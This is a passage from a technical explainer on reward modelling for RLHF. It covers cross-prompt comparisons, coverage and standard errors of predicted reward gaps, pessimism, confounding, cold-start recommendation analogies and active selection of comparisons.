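Sun and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer label errors. They assume that an annotator picks the truly better response with probability $\sigma(\beta\,|\text{gap}|)$, where $\beta$ now measures the annotator's skill, so wider gaps mean fewer mistakes. If the scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and $\beta$ is 1, annotators label 67.5% of random same-prompt pairs correctly. With a variance of 10, they label 84.3% correctly. Pairing responses from different prompts widens the typical gap because prompts also differ in their average score. If those averages follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and the variance within each prompt is also 1, the total variance is 2 and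 the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that random cross-prompt pairing never lowers the expected share of correct labels for a broad class of score distributions and error rates.

But a correct label can provide very little information. In the Bradley–Terry model, for a given difference in features, the information in a choice is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of one outcome. This product is 0.25 when the reward gap is 0 and about 0.045 when the gap is 3. The same paper's convergence theory implies that compared pairs should be fairly close in reward. Cross-prompt pairs may help as much through their larger feature differences as through cleaner labels, since two nearly identical responses provide almost no information for a regression.

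The bigger weakness is that the annotators were reward models, called golden reward models, with random errors added. If these learned from same-prompt comparisons, as reward models usually do, their own offsets were undetermined, and the cross-prompt labels partly reflected arbitrary offsets from their training. In the simulation, a gap of a given size was also as easy to judge across prompts as within one, which may not be true for people. The golden reward model that supplied the labels also graded the results. So the experiment shows that cross-prompt comparisons help when annotators have a consistent scale across prompts, but not whether people have one.

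### Whether people can make these comparisons

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collected 2,000 comparisons from crowdworkers on Reddit summaries and on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Some comparisons were between responses to the same prompt, and others were between responses to different prompts. The crowdworkers could also call a pair equal.

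| Data | Agreement within a prompt | Agreement across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 70.1% | 68.8% |

Agreement fell by 7 points on summaries and by 1.3 points on helpfulness, when it should have risen if wider gaps made cross-prompt comparisons easier. If the comparisons were divided evenly among the four cells, the drop on helpfulness is well within chance, but the drop on summaries probably is not. People can evidently make cross-prompt judgments, and on helpfulness they make them about as reliably as same-prompt comparisons, but the results show no sign of the improvement in label quality that Sun and colleagues' theorem predicts.

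When annotators compared responses to different prompts, they preferred one of the two in 71% of cases. In one example, the first response suggested that a scratching dog might have dry skin and need a bath, and the second declined to give a chili recipe. Each had lost the comparison on its own prompt. The annotator preferred the first because it answered the question in its prompt. When one response had won on its own prompt and the other had lost, annotators did not prefer the winner in about 48% of cases. Some of that is noise, but it fits the idea that winning on a prompt with poor responses is no evidence of quality.

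Bansal and colleagues also trained language models on such comparisons, labeled by ChatGPT. For the same total number of comparisons, training on an even mixture of same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons gave a win rate on summaries 4.2 percentage points higher than training on same-prompt comparisons alone. This supports Sun and colleagues' result with a different kind of annotator, although ChatGPT also judged which summaries won.

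Very different prompts remain a problem. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a response about cooking fried rice, which should be helpful, and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi, which should avoid harm. They suggest pairing similar prompts. A developer could then link taps to fuse boxes, fuse boxes to cleaning chemicals, and chemicals to medicines, but errors build up along the chain. Without help from shared features, it takes about 16 comparisons to measure the gap between two nearly equal responses to within a standard error of 0.5. Over ten such links, the standard error grows to about 1.6, which is larger than most of the gaps in the sink example.

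The offset also depends on how the question is worded. A thorough answer about a squeaky door could rank above a passable one about a child's medicine if the question is "Which response answers its own question better?", but below it if the question is "Which response would do the reader more good?" The developer therefore has to choose the wording that suits the intended use of the scores.

### Votes that both responses are bad

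Annotators can also supply information about the offset without leaving the prompt, if they are allowed to reject both responses. To use Chatbot Arena's "Tie (both bad)" votes in Prompt-to-Leaderboard, Frick and colleagues added an imaginary bad model whose coefficient is always zero. If the two real models have coefficients $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ on a prompt, and $\varphi_A=e^{\beta_A}$ and $\varphi_B=e^{\beta_B}$, then

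$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{\varphi_A}{\varphi_A+\lambda\varphi_B+1},\qquad P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+\varphi_A+\varphi_B}.$$

The parameter $\lambda \geq 1$ controls how common ordinary ties are. When both coefficients are 0, the model predicts that a third of voters will call both responses bad. Adding 2 to both leaves the gap at zero but cuts that prediction to 6%. A shared offset now changes the predictions, so the votes can determine it.

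*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) applies the idea to individual responses, with a formula equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 1. A response's score is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks it rather than rejecting every response. Suppose that on the tap question 60% of annotators pick the first response, 20% the second, and 20% reject both. The scores are $\log(60/20)=1.10$ and $\log(20/20)=0$. On the dose question the shares are 30%, 10% and 60%, so the scores are −0.69 and −1.79. The gap is 1.10 in both cases, so an ordinary reward model would not distinguish the two prompts. With the rejections included, the developer can see that neither dose response is good enough.

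A score of zero then means "just acceptable for this prompt", and Rho and Lee expect people to set a stricter standard for factual questions than for creative ones. Such scores work well as a threshold for showing answers to users, but less well for ranking answers to different prompts by quality, because a response that scores 0.5 against a strict standard may be better than one that scores 1 against a lax one.

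Even when zero marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses, best-of-N sampling can select unacceptable responses that score above it, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Rho and Lee tested this on 1,000 movie-review prompts, with a sentiment classifier standing in for human judgment. The number of unacceptable responses scoring above zero rose from 104 with one response per prompt to 210 with the best of 32. Generating two batches of 16 and raising the threshold to allow for the number of responses cut the errors to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The classifier applied the same standard to every prompt, so the test does not show how consistently people would use the option to reject both responses.

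Some projects already collect such votes. The annotation instructions in *Aya Model* (2024), a paper about a multilingual language model, include "Both good" and "Both bad" options. HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but according to Rho and Lee, its creators excluded those cases before training. Rho and Lee also warn against rebalancing the data when rejections are common. By their formula, discarding half the rejections at random would raise every score by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which would move some unacceptable responses above zero.

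If the how-to developer added a "both bad" button, votes cast with it would set the zero point for questions about sinks, doors and kettles. Nobody has voted on dose questions, so the network would have to extrapolate the zero point there along with everything else.

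## Checking whether the training comparisons cover a new prompt

Even where the prompt offset cancels, the reward gaps can be wrong, because the training comparisons may provide plenty of information about one weight and hardly any about another. Coverage is the extent to which the training comparisons contain the feature differences that matter on the new prompt. A developer can calculate coverage if the reward is linear in known features.

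### The standard error of a predicted gap

Let $\Delta_k$ be the feature difference between the two responses in training comparison $k$, and $p_k$ the chance that the first one wins. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, use the Fisher information matrix to add up what all the comparisons contribute:

$$I=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\Delta_k\Delta_k^\top.$$

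With enough comparisons, the errors in the estimated weights $\hat w$ are roughly normal, with covariance $I^{-1}$. If two responses to a new prompt differ by $\delta$, the standard error of the predicted gap is therefore

$$\text{SE}(\delta^\top\hat w)=\sqrt{\delta^\top I^{-1}\delta}.$$

Suppose the how-to developer has 1,000 comparisons. In 990 of them, the responses differ by one point of detail and have equal caution. In the other 10, they differ by one point of caution and have equal detail. If outcomes are close to even, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.25. The information about the weight on detail is 990 × 0.25 = 247.5, which gives a standard error of $1/\sqrt{247.5}$, or 0.064. The information about caution is only 2.5, so its standard error is 0.63. (Using the probabilities implied by weights of 0.8 and 0.5 instead of 0.25 changes these to 0.069 and 0.65.)

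On the leaking-tap question, one response had one more point of detail and one less of caution, and the predicted gap was 0.3. The standard error of this gap is $\sqrt{0.064^2+0.63^2}$, or about 0.64, nearly all of it from caution. The 95% interval runs from −0.95 to 1.55, so the share of people who would choose the more detailed response could be anywhere from 28% to 82%, and the developer learns very little from the model's prediction of 57%. If the two responses differed only by a point of detail, the interval would be 66% to 72%. With the same number of labels split evenly, 500 comparisons on each feature, the interval for the original pair would have been 51% to 63%.

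Counting comparisons feature by feature can mislead, though. Suppose all 1,000 comparisons trade one point of detail against one point of caution. The developer can then estimate the difference between the two weights, with a standard error of 0.063, but not either weight separately. That difference is enough for the leaking-tap question, but the same data would be useless if one response were both more detailed and more cautious than the other. The developer should therefore calculate the standard error for pairs of responses that the language model actually writes.

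The formula needs $p_k$, which depends on the unknown weights. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) drops the factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ and uses the feature differences alone. The resulting matrix depends only on which pairs people see, so a developer can check it before paying for labels. If its smallest eigenvalue is positive, the comparisons provide at least some information about every combination of features. A developer can also use the matrix to choose what to label next, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) suggest in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* looking for the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst.

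Real intervals should usually be wider than this simple calculation suggests. Treating the 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine responses as independent overstates the information they contain; Zhu and colleagues derive the correct variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) finds that differences between annotators add a further term to the variance. Looking at many gaps at once also raises the chance that at least one interval is wrong. The standard Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.94 when comparing the top response of 16 with the other 15 at 95% overall confidence.

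*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) applied the same method to Chatbot Arena, with five language models as the items and prompt length as a feature. The dataset had about 55,000 votes. For short prompts, the data supported some clear rankings. The intervals widened as prompts got longer, and in the limit of extreme length every model could have ranked anywhere from first to fifth. This happened because each model's score was a linear function of prompt length, so the ranking in that limit depended only on the slopes, and the votes were not enough to establish which slopes were larger.

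### A weight that no comparison has measured

If no comparison has two responses that differ in caution, the information about the weight on caution is zero. The information matrix then has no inverse, so the weight has no finite standard error. The same is true of $v$, the extra weight on caution for dose questions.

A regularized fit still returns an estimate of the weight $v$ when no comparison carries information about it. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}v^2$ to the loss to discourage large values of $v$. The best estimate is then zero. If the developer also adds $\lambda$ to the information when calculating the standard error, as some methods do, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 1 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.1 when $\lambda$ is 100. A stronger penalty makes the weight look better measured, even though the comparisons contribute nothing to the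 standard error. A coverage check should therefore start from the information matrix without the penalty.

### Pessimism and its guarantees

Researchers have studied how to handle uneven coverage in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a review, explains that when choosing among several options, one with few samples can look best by luck, even if the data contain plenty of evidence for another good option. Picking the option with the highest estimate is therefore safe only if every option has enough data. Pessimism instead picks the option whose confidence interval has the highest lower bound. This needs good coverage only of the best option, or of another that is good enough.

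Suppose the developer scores two answers about the tap relative to an ordinary one. Answer A has one more point of detail than the ordinary answer, and answer B has two more points of caution. The estimated weights put A ahead of the ordinary answer by 0.8 and B ahead by 1.0, so B ranks higher on the plain estimate. With 990 comparisons on detail and 10 on caution, the lower ends of the 95% intervals are 0.68 for A and −1.48 for B, so A ranks higher under pessimism.

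Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee for this approach. They assume that the reward is linear in known, fixed features, that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that the features and weights have limited size. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\Delta_k\Delta_k^\top$ over $n$ comparisons, and let $u$ be the average features of the best responses minus those of a reference response. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the average reward lost by choosing pessimistically is at most

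$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\alpha)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The last factor measures coverage and has the same form as the standard error. The number $\gamma$ is $p(1-p)$ at a gap equal to the largest score the assumptions allow. If scores can reach 3, $\gamma$ is about 0.045, which makes the bound 22 times larger than with $\gamma=1$. The bound shows how the loss depends on coverage and sample size, but it doesn't give a developer a usable interval. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this dependence by more than a constant factor.

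Pairwise comparisons don't determine a prompt's offset, so the uncertainty in an absolute score can be unlimited. Subtracting the features of a reference response cancels the offset. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

They also constructed a problem with four possible responses in which picking the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the number of comparisons $n$, while the loss from pessimism shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$. The first loss persists only if some relevant difference between responses remains poorly covered as the data grow, which is plausible in practice if a developer keeps adding comparisons of the same kind.

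In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the plain estimate is enough. Their result differs because their objective includes the usual drift penalty. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best policy can make a response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times more likely than the reference model does. This limits how likely the policy can make a response that the reference model almost never writes, so the penalty provides much of the protection that pessimism would. Zhu and colleagues had already offered a similar justification for the penalty.

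The guarantee also depends on how well the data cover the reference model's own responses. Wu and colleagues measure this with a coefficient that compares how often the reference model would write a pair of responses with how often the pair occurs in the data, taking the worst case over all prompts and pairs. It equals 1 if the training responses have the same distribution as the reference model's. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to this coefficient and to

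$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}.$$

This is about 120 when $\beta$ is 1 and 1.8 million when $\beta$ is 0.2, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty decreases.

Coverage is also central to other recent results. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that coverage usually limits offline learning more than model complexity does, and notes that even with five features, very poor coverage would require an enormous dataset. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies tasks with several steps where people judge only the whole sequence. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the individual steps a good policy takes, which is easier than covering entire sequences. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that when the dataset isn't fixed, comparing responses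 from the latest policy can improve coverage from one round to the next.

None of this covers a change in people's criteria. Zhu and colleagues assume one set of weights for all prompts and, like Wu and colleagues, assume that the policy will face prompts from the same source as the training prompts. On a dose question where the true weight on caution is 1.5, answer B would score 3.0 above the ordinary answer, and answer A would score only 0.8 above it. Because the how-to comparisons covered detail well and caution badly, a pessimistic method would still select A, which would make the developer's problem worse.

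### Overlap and confounding

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) frames the same problem as one of cause and effect. The prompt and the two responses correspond to a medical treatment, and the labeler's choice is the outcome. Predicting a choice on a new prompt then means predicting the outcome of a treatment that nobody has received.

In medicine, a standard requirement for such predictions is overlap, meaning that every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving every treatment. No preference dataset could meet this requirement for individual texts, since nearly every text is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features of the prompt and response. They assume that a limited set of these features determines the reward, and that every combination of them can occur in the data. If nothing else influences both which texts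 people see and what they choose, the preference on a new prompt equals the average preference in training comparisons with the same features.

The fuse-box comparisons may overlap with dose questions if danger changes people's preferences, but not if medicine itself does. A linear model can work with less than full overlap because it assumes that a point of caution has the same value at every level. The developer has to rely on that assumption wherever data are missing.

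Overlap can also exist but be limited. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, in which each response is rated for truthfulness and instruction following. They generated the labels from a true reward defined as a quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating. They then trained reward models, which took only the text as input, on datasets with different correlations between the two ratings. One test set had the same correlation as the training data. The other had a negative correlation, so responses rated high on one measure tended to be rated low on the other.

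| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly moved, while accuracy on the other test set fell by nearly seven points. Correlated training data explains only part of the difference between the columns, because the first row already has an accuracy gap of 4.8 points. Pairs in which one response is better on one quality but worse on the other probably have smaller reward gaps and are harder to rank. But the accuracy gap roughly doubles to 9.8 points in the last row. Across all of UltraFeedback, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice.

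The standard error formula predicts this pattern. Suppose two features vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard error is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$ times as large for a pair in which one response has more of one feature and less of the other as for a pair in which one response has more of both. The ratio is 2 at a correlation of 0.6 and 4.4 at 0.9. More data would eventually solve this problem unless the correlation is perfect.

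Confounding is harder to fix. It occurs when something outside the texts affects both which prompts a person labels and what that person prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions and prefer more technical answers. A reward model could attribute the experts' taste to the subject of the question, and then score technical answers higher for ordinary patients too.

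The how-to developer could have this problem too. Suppose electricians write most of the questions about fuse boxes, label the answers themselves, and find warnings tiresome. The regression would estimate that danger reduces the weight on caution, and that estimate would carry over to questions about medicine doses. More labels from the same electricians would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Assigning prompts to labelers at random would break the link between how dangerous a prompt is and who labels it.

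To test the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, adding synthetic labels so that every pair had one for each objective. The reward models received the objective for each comparison as an input. When every training prompt came with its usual objective, accuracy on prompts with the other objective was just under 55% for all three designs they tried. Accuracy improved when the training data included some of these mismatched cases, where a prompt came with the other objective. Giving each objective its own output layer also helped, as did training the shared features to carry less information about the objective, but neither change made up for having no mismatched cases in the training data.

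### Why a narrow interval can still be wrong

A predicted gap can be wrong because the developer has too few comparisons of the right kind, or because the weights are different on the new prompts. The interval accounts for only the first. In the table, the mix of detail and caution comparisons stays at 99 to 1 and the estimated gap stays at 0.3.

| Training comparisons | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | Predicted share choosing the more detailed response |
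|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.64 | −0.95 to 1.55 | 28% to 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.69 | 48% to 67% |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 54% to 60% |

For the leaking tap, where the true share is 57%, every row is right and the last is the most useful. For the dose question, the true gap is −0.7 and the true share is 33%. The first interval contains the true value, but only because the interval is so wide. With 10,000 comparisons the interval excludes the true value, and with 100,000 the developer would be confident that most people prefer a response that only 33% would prefer.

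The developer can widen the interval to allow for a change in the weights, but must base the amount on something other than the how-to comparisons. Suppose the developer thinks the weight on caution could easily be a point higher or lower for medicine, and represents this as a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the gap then rises from 0.40 to 1.40, and the interval for the share becomes 12% to 93%, which fairly reflects how little can be learned about this choice from the how-to data.

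### When the network learns the features

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) calculates the information matrix from a reward model's last hidden state and uses it to choose which comparisons to label. The calculation treats the layers beneath the head as fixed. If training also changes those layers, the features in that hidden state are themselves estimates, and the standard error leaves out their uncertainty.

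The strict formula can also fail when there are more hidden numbers than comparisons. With 4,096 hidden numbers, 1,000 comparisons can provide information about at most 1,000 independent directions, leaving at least 3,096 with none. Almost any new pair of responses will differ in some of those directions, so the formula will give no finite standard error. In practice, developers add a penalty, and the standard error then depends partly on the penalty's strength, as $v$ did.

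A network can also lose a feature that wasn't needed to fit the training comparisons. If caution hardly affected the how-to labels, training may leave little trace of it in the last hidden state. Two dose responses that differ greatly in caution could then have almost the same features. With $\delta$ close to zero, the formula gives a gap and a standard error close to zero. Coverage would look excellent because the network had discarded the difference that mattered. A developer can test for this by changing how cautious a response is and checking whether the hidden state changes.

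*RewardUQ* (2026) notes that reward models normally give no interval. Liu and colleagues say that finding valid methods for the realistic case, where annotators are mixed and comparisons are chosen as data is collected, is largely an open problem. Developers often use rougher signals instead, such as distance from the training data or disagreement among an ensemble of models. Whichever they use, they should repeat the check after reinforcement learning, since the trained policy may write responses that were rare or absent when people made the comparisons.

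*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. If reward models behave this way, two very unfamiliar responses would get similar scores, and the predicted preference would be near 50%. That would be reasonable for the pair, but best-of-N could still choose badly. An unfamiliar response with a middling score, such as the table of doses by body weight, would beat any familiar response with a low score, even if the unfamiliar one were actually worse. This tendency also wouldn't help much with an ordinary answer about ibuprofen, because its wording may be close to text the network was trained on. The score would then follow the how-to weights.

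## Handling a prompt with no comparisons: methods from cold-start recommendation

When a streaming service adds a film that nobody has watched, it has to decide whom to show it to. Engineers call this a cold start, which means predicting preferences about an item or user with little or no data. The survey *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) distinguishes a strict cold start, with no data at all, from a normal one, with only a few ratings or clicks. The how-to developer faces a strict cold start on medicine doses until the first labels arrive.

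### Why matrix factorisation fails on a new item

Matrix factorisation is a standard way to recommend items that other people have already rated. It treats the ratings as a large table, mostly empty, with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each user $u$ gets a short list of numbers $p_u$ (the user's factors), and each item $i$ gets a list $q_i$ of the same length. The predicted rating is $p_u^\top q_i$. Nobody decides in advance what the factors mean. The algorithm picks the values that minimise

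$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} \big(R_{ui}-p_u^\top q_i\big)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\|p_u\|^2+\sum_i\|q_i\|^2\Big),$$

where $R_{ui}$ is a known rating, measured from the average, and the last term discourages large factors.

If a user has factors (1.2, −0.3) and a film has factors (1.0, 0.5), the predicted rating is 1.05 above average. If a film has no ratings, its factors appear only in the penalty, which is smallest when they are all zero, so the predicted rating is exactly average for every user. Without the penalty, any factors would fit equally well, as was the case for the weight $v$ on caution in dose questions.

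### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to predict an item's factors from its content. An engineer fits the factorisation to the rated films, then trains a second model to predict each film's factors from its description, cast or soundtrack. The second model can then predict factors for the new film. If they are (0.9, 0.4), the same user's predicted rating is 0.96. According to *Bridging the Topological Divide* (2026), DeepMusic pioneered this approach with neural networks, using text and sound.

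Content that looks similar doesn't always appeal to the same people. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) describes tests at the streaming service Tubi, where item vectors trained on viewing patterns worked better for promoting new titles than vectors based on meaning alone. Filling in missing content features improved the results further.

Hybrid models combine content with ratings. One older approach estimates missing ratings from content, then runs ordinary factorisation. Another starts each item with a vector computed from its content and lets training adjust it as ratings come in. *Let It Go?* (2025) explains that freezing the content vectors makes recommendations worse, but if training moves the vectors of rated items, a new item's unadjusted vector no longer fits the space the model has learned.

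The remaining remedy is to simulate cold starts during training. DropoutNet randomly removes the factors learned from ratings, so the network has to make some of its training predictions from content alone. This trains it for new items, which arrive without such factors.

*Keeping the Index Open* (2026) compared several methods after removing every interaction with 742 of 3,706 items from the training data. It scored each method by Recall@20, the share of the items a user chose that appear in the top 20 recommendations.

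| Method | Recall@20 on the hidden items |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | about 0.03 |
| Similarity to the user's last item, with no training | 0.058 |
| DropoutNet | 0.094 |
| Heater, another cold-start method | 0.106 |
| ALDI, another cold-start method | 0.124 |
| The paper's own content-only model | 0.172 |

Picking 20 of the 742 hidden items at random would score 0.027, so matrix factorisation was barely better than chance. The best model had no cold-start training, and the text-based versions of DropoutNet and Heater did no better than the untrained similarity rule. Training with some ratings hidden evidently can't make up for poor content features.

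### Where the analogy with reward models breaks

In reward modelling, the prompt corresponds to the user and the response to the item. The prompt determines how much each quality counts, and the response has more or less of each. A standard reward model is then a content-only recommender, since it computes everything from text. Prompt-to-Leaderboard is a mixed case because it predicts from the text of a new prompt, but the language models it ranks have already received thousands of votes.

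In ordinary reward modelling, the responses are new as well. A film has ratings from many users, but a response normally answers only one prompt, so each column in a table of prompts and responses would have entries in only one row. Without shared responses, factorisation couldn't relate one prompt to another. An engineer therefore can't fit good factors first and then learn to predict them from text, so the reward model has to learn useful features directly from the comparisons.

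The usual fallback for new users also works poorly for reward models. A recommender with no data on a new user can suggest popular items, which usually does no harm. The equivalent for a reward model is to score a response independently of the prompt, but a response that people like on most prompts may be a bad answer to a question about dosage.

Hiding data also works somewhat differently for reward models. A reward model already scores every response from its text, but its training doesn't simulate encountering an unfamiliar subject. To simulate that, the developer would have to hold back whole kinds of prompt during training.

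Finally, most preference datasets have only one judgment per pair. If a labeler prefers the cautious answer about ibuprofen, the developer can't tell whether most people would agree.

### The prompt-specific residual

Even good features leave something out. People asking about a child's medicine may want more caution than the danger of the task would predict, and the right amount may differ between ibuprofen and cough syrup. The prompt-specific residual is the part of people's preferences on one prompt that its features do not predict. In the linear model it is an extra list of weights $e(x)$ for each prompt, so the true gap between two responses with feature difference $\delta$ is

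$$\delta^\top w(x)+\delta^\top e(x).$$

The term $u_i$ in Fan and colleagues' model was specific to a single item. Here, all responses to a prompt share the same residual, so a comparison between any two of them can provide information about it.

Suppose the features predict a gap of 1 and the residual's contribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without the residual, 73% of people would choose the higher-scoring response. With it, the gap could be 2 on one prompt and 0 on another, and the developer has to average the probability over the possible gaps. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, use a standard approximation for a gap with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

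$$P\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

With both equal to 1, the fraction is 0.85 and the probability is about 0.70.

Although the drop from 0.73 to 0.70 is small, the model has the order wrong on about 16% of such prompts. On these prompts, the residual is below −1, which makes the true gap negative. Most of these reversals are mild, and on average about 62% of people prefer the response that the model ranked lower.

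To estimate the size of the residual, the developer needs at least two people to judge some of the same pairs. With a residual of this size, two labelers would agree about 64% of the time. If there were no residual and every pair were a 70–30 choice, they would agree 58% of the time. With one label per pair, 70% of choices would go to the higher-scoring response in both cases.

### Updating the residual with a few labels

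When two responses differ by one unit of a feature, a near-even comparison between them provides about 0.25 units of information about that feature's weight, so four such comparisons provide about 1. If the residual has a prior variance of 1, its precision (the inverse of the variance) rises from 1 to 2, which halves the variance. At a reward gap of 1, each comparison provides only about 0.20, so halving the variance takes five comparisons.

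If one response to the ibuprofen question has a point more detail and a point less caution than the other, the how-to weights of 0.8 for detail and 0.5 for caution predict a gap of 0.3 in its favor. This example treats those weights as exact and gives the residual on caution a standard deviation of 1. If one of four labelers picks the more detailed response, the best estimate of the gap falls to about −0.35. The model then ranks the cautious response first, which is correct if the true gap is −0.7.

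But four labels may not be enough to correct the order. If 33% of people would choose the more detailed response, there is about a 40% chance that at least two of the four labelers will choose it, in which case the estimate stays positive and the order is still wrong.

Labels on the ibuprofen question also help with other dose questions, to the extent that those questions share the residual. Suppose that before any labels, the variance on each dose question is 1, of which 0.6 is common to all dose questions and 0.4 is particular to each one. The developer can collect 40 near-even comparisons and wants to score a dose question outside the labeled set.

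| How the developer spends 40 comparisons | Variance left on another dose question |
|---|---|
| 40 on one prompt | 0.67 |
| 4 on each of 10 prompts | 0.51 |
| 1 on each of 40 prompts | 0.49 |

Spreading the labels across many prompts is clearly better than concentrating them on a few, but collecting four per prompt works almost as well as collecting one. If several people judge the same pair, collecting four also lets the developer estimate the size of the residual. No amount of labeling on other prompts can bring the variance below 0.4.

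### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Active learning means using the current model to choose what to label next. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the uncertain weights, including the residual. One more comparison with feature difference $\delta$ multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by

$$1+p(1-p)\,\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta.$$

A larger determinant means less total uncertainty, and picking comparisons to maximise it is called D-optimal design. In the ibuprofen example, the variance is 1 on caution and about 0.004 on detail. Comparing a near-even pair that differs by a point of caution multiplies the determinant by 1.25, while comparing one that differs by a point of detail multiplies it by 1.001, so the developer should ask about caution.

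A simpler rule, entropy sampling, picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50–50. It can waste labels, because two nearly identical responses are also a toss-up. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) avoids this by choosing the comparisons expected to most reduce uncertainty about the model's weights, which in practice are pairs on which plausible versions of the model disagree. *Reviving The Classics* points out that BALD leads to D-optimal design when the uncertainty is normally distributed.

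D-optimal design is meant to reduce uncertainty about every weight, including those that don't matter for doses. If the developer knows which prompts the model will have to score, G-optimal design is closer to what they need, because it minimises the variance of predictions on chosen cases. *Reviving The Classics* prefers D-optimality partly because it doesn't require specifying those cases.

### What trials of active choice found

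*Reviving The Classics* compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using responses from three language models. In each round, the rules selected pairs from a random sample of 20,000 candidates, and existing reward models supplied the labels. D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable results. It also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining.

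A large batch of prompts chosen at once can contain many versions of the same question. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) deals with this by rewarding variety among the selected prompts as well as uncertainty.

Uncertainty alone did less well in a larger trial that Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They had 30 language models respond to the UltraFeedback prompts, used different rules to pick one pair per prompt, and had a language model judge the responses. They then trained a reward model on each set of comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark on which the untrained starting model scored 0.290.

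| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: greatest uncertainty about the preference | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two responses that might be the best | 0.224 |
| DeltaUCB: largest gap that is still plausible | 0.339 |

Choosing by uncertainty was no better than choosing at random, given that Melikidze and colleagues count differences below 0.02 as noise. Looking for the best response was worse, because it tends to pair two good responses that differ little. DeltaUCB probably does well for the same reasons cross-prompt comparisons do, which are that wide gaps usually come with larger feature differences and fewer labeling errors.

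In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models directly on comparisons of the models' own latest responses and found that an active selection rule had no consistent advantage over random choice. The active rule took about 20 times as long per round, and its main benefit was preventing occasional collapses in the general ability of one small model, Gemma-2B. The study tested one selection rule on models of up to seven billion parameters, and it trained policies instead of reward models. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current model's responses are already so relevant that it learns nearly as much from a random sample.

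The best rule for choosing which pairs to compare also depends on the amount of noise. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated rankings of 5 to 25 items without features. Entropy sampling recovered the order best at low and moderate noise, but at the highest noise level a rule that tried to separate the items' scores did better. In one setting, entropy sampling covered only 49% of the possible pairs. Making a fifth of the choices at random raised coverage to 72% with little effect on accuracy.

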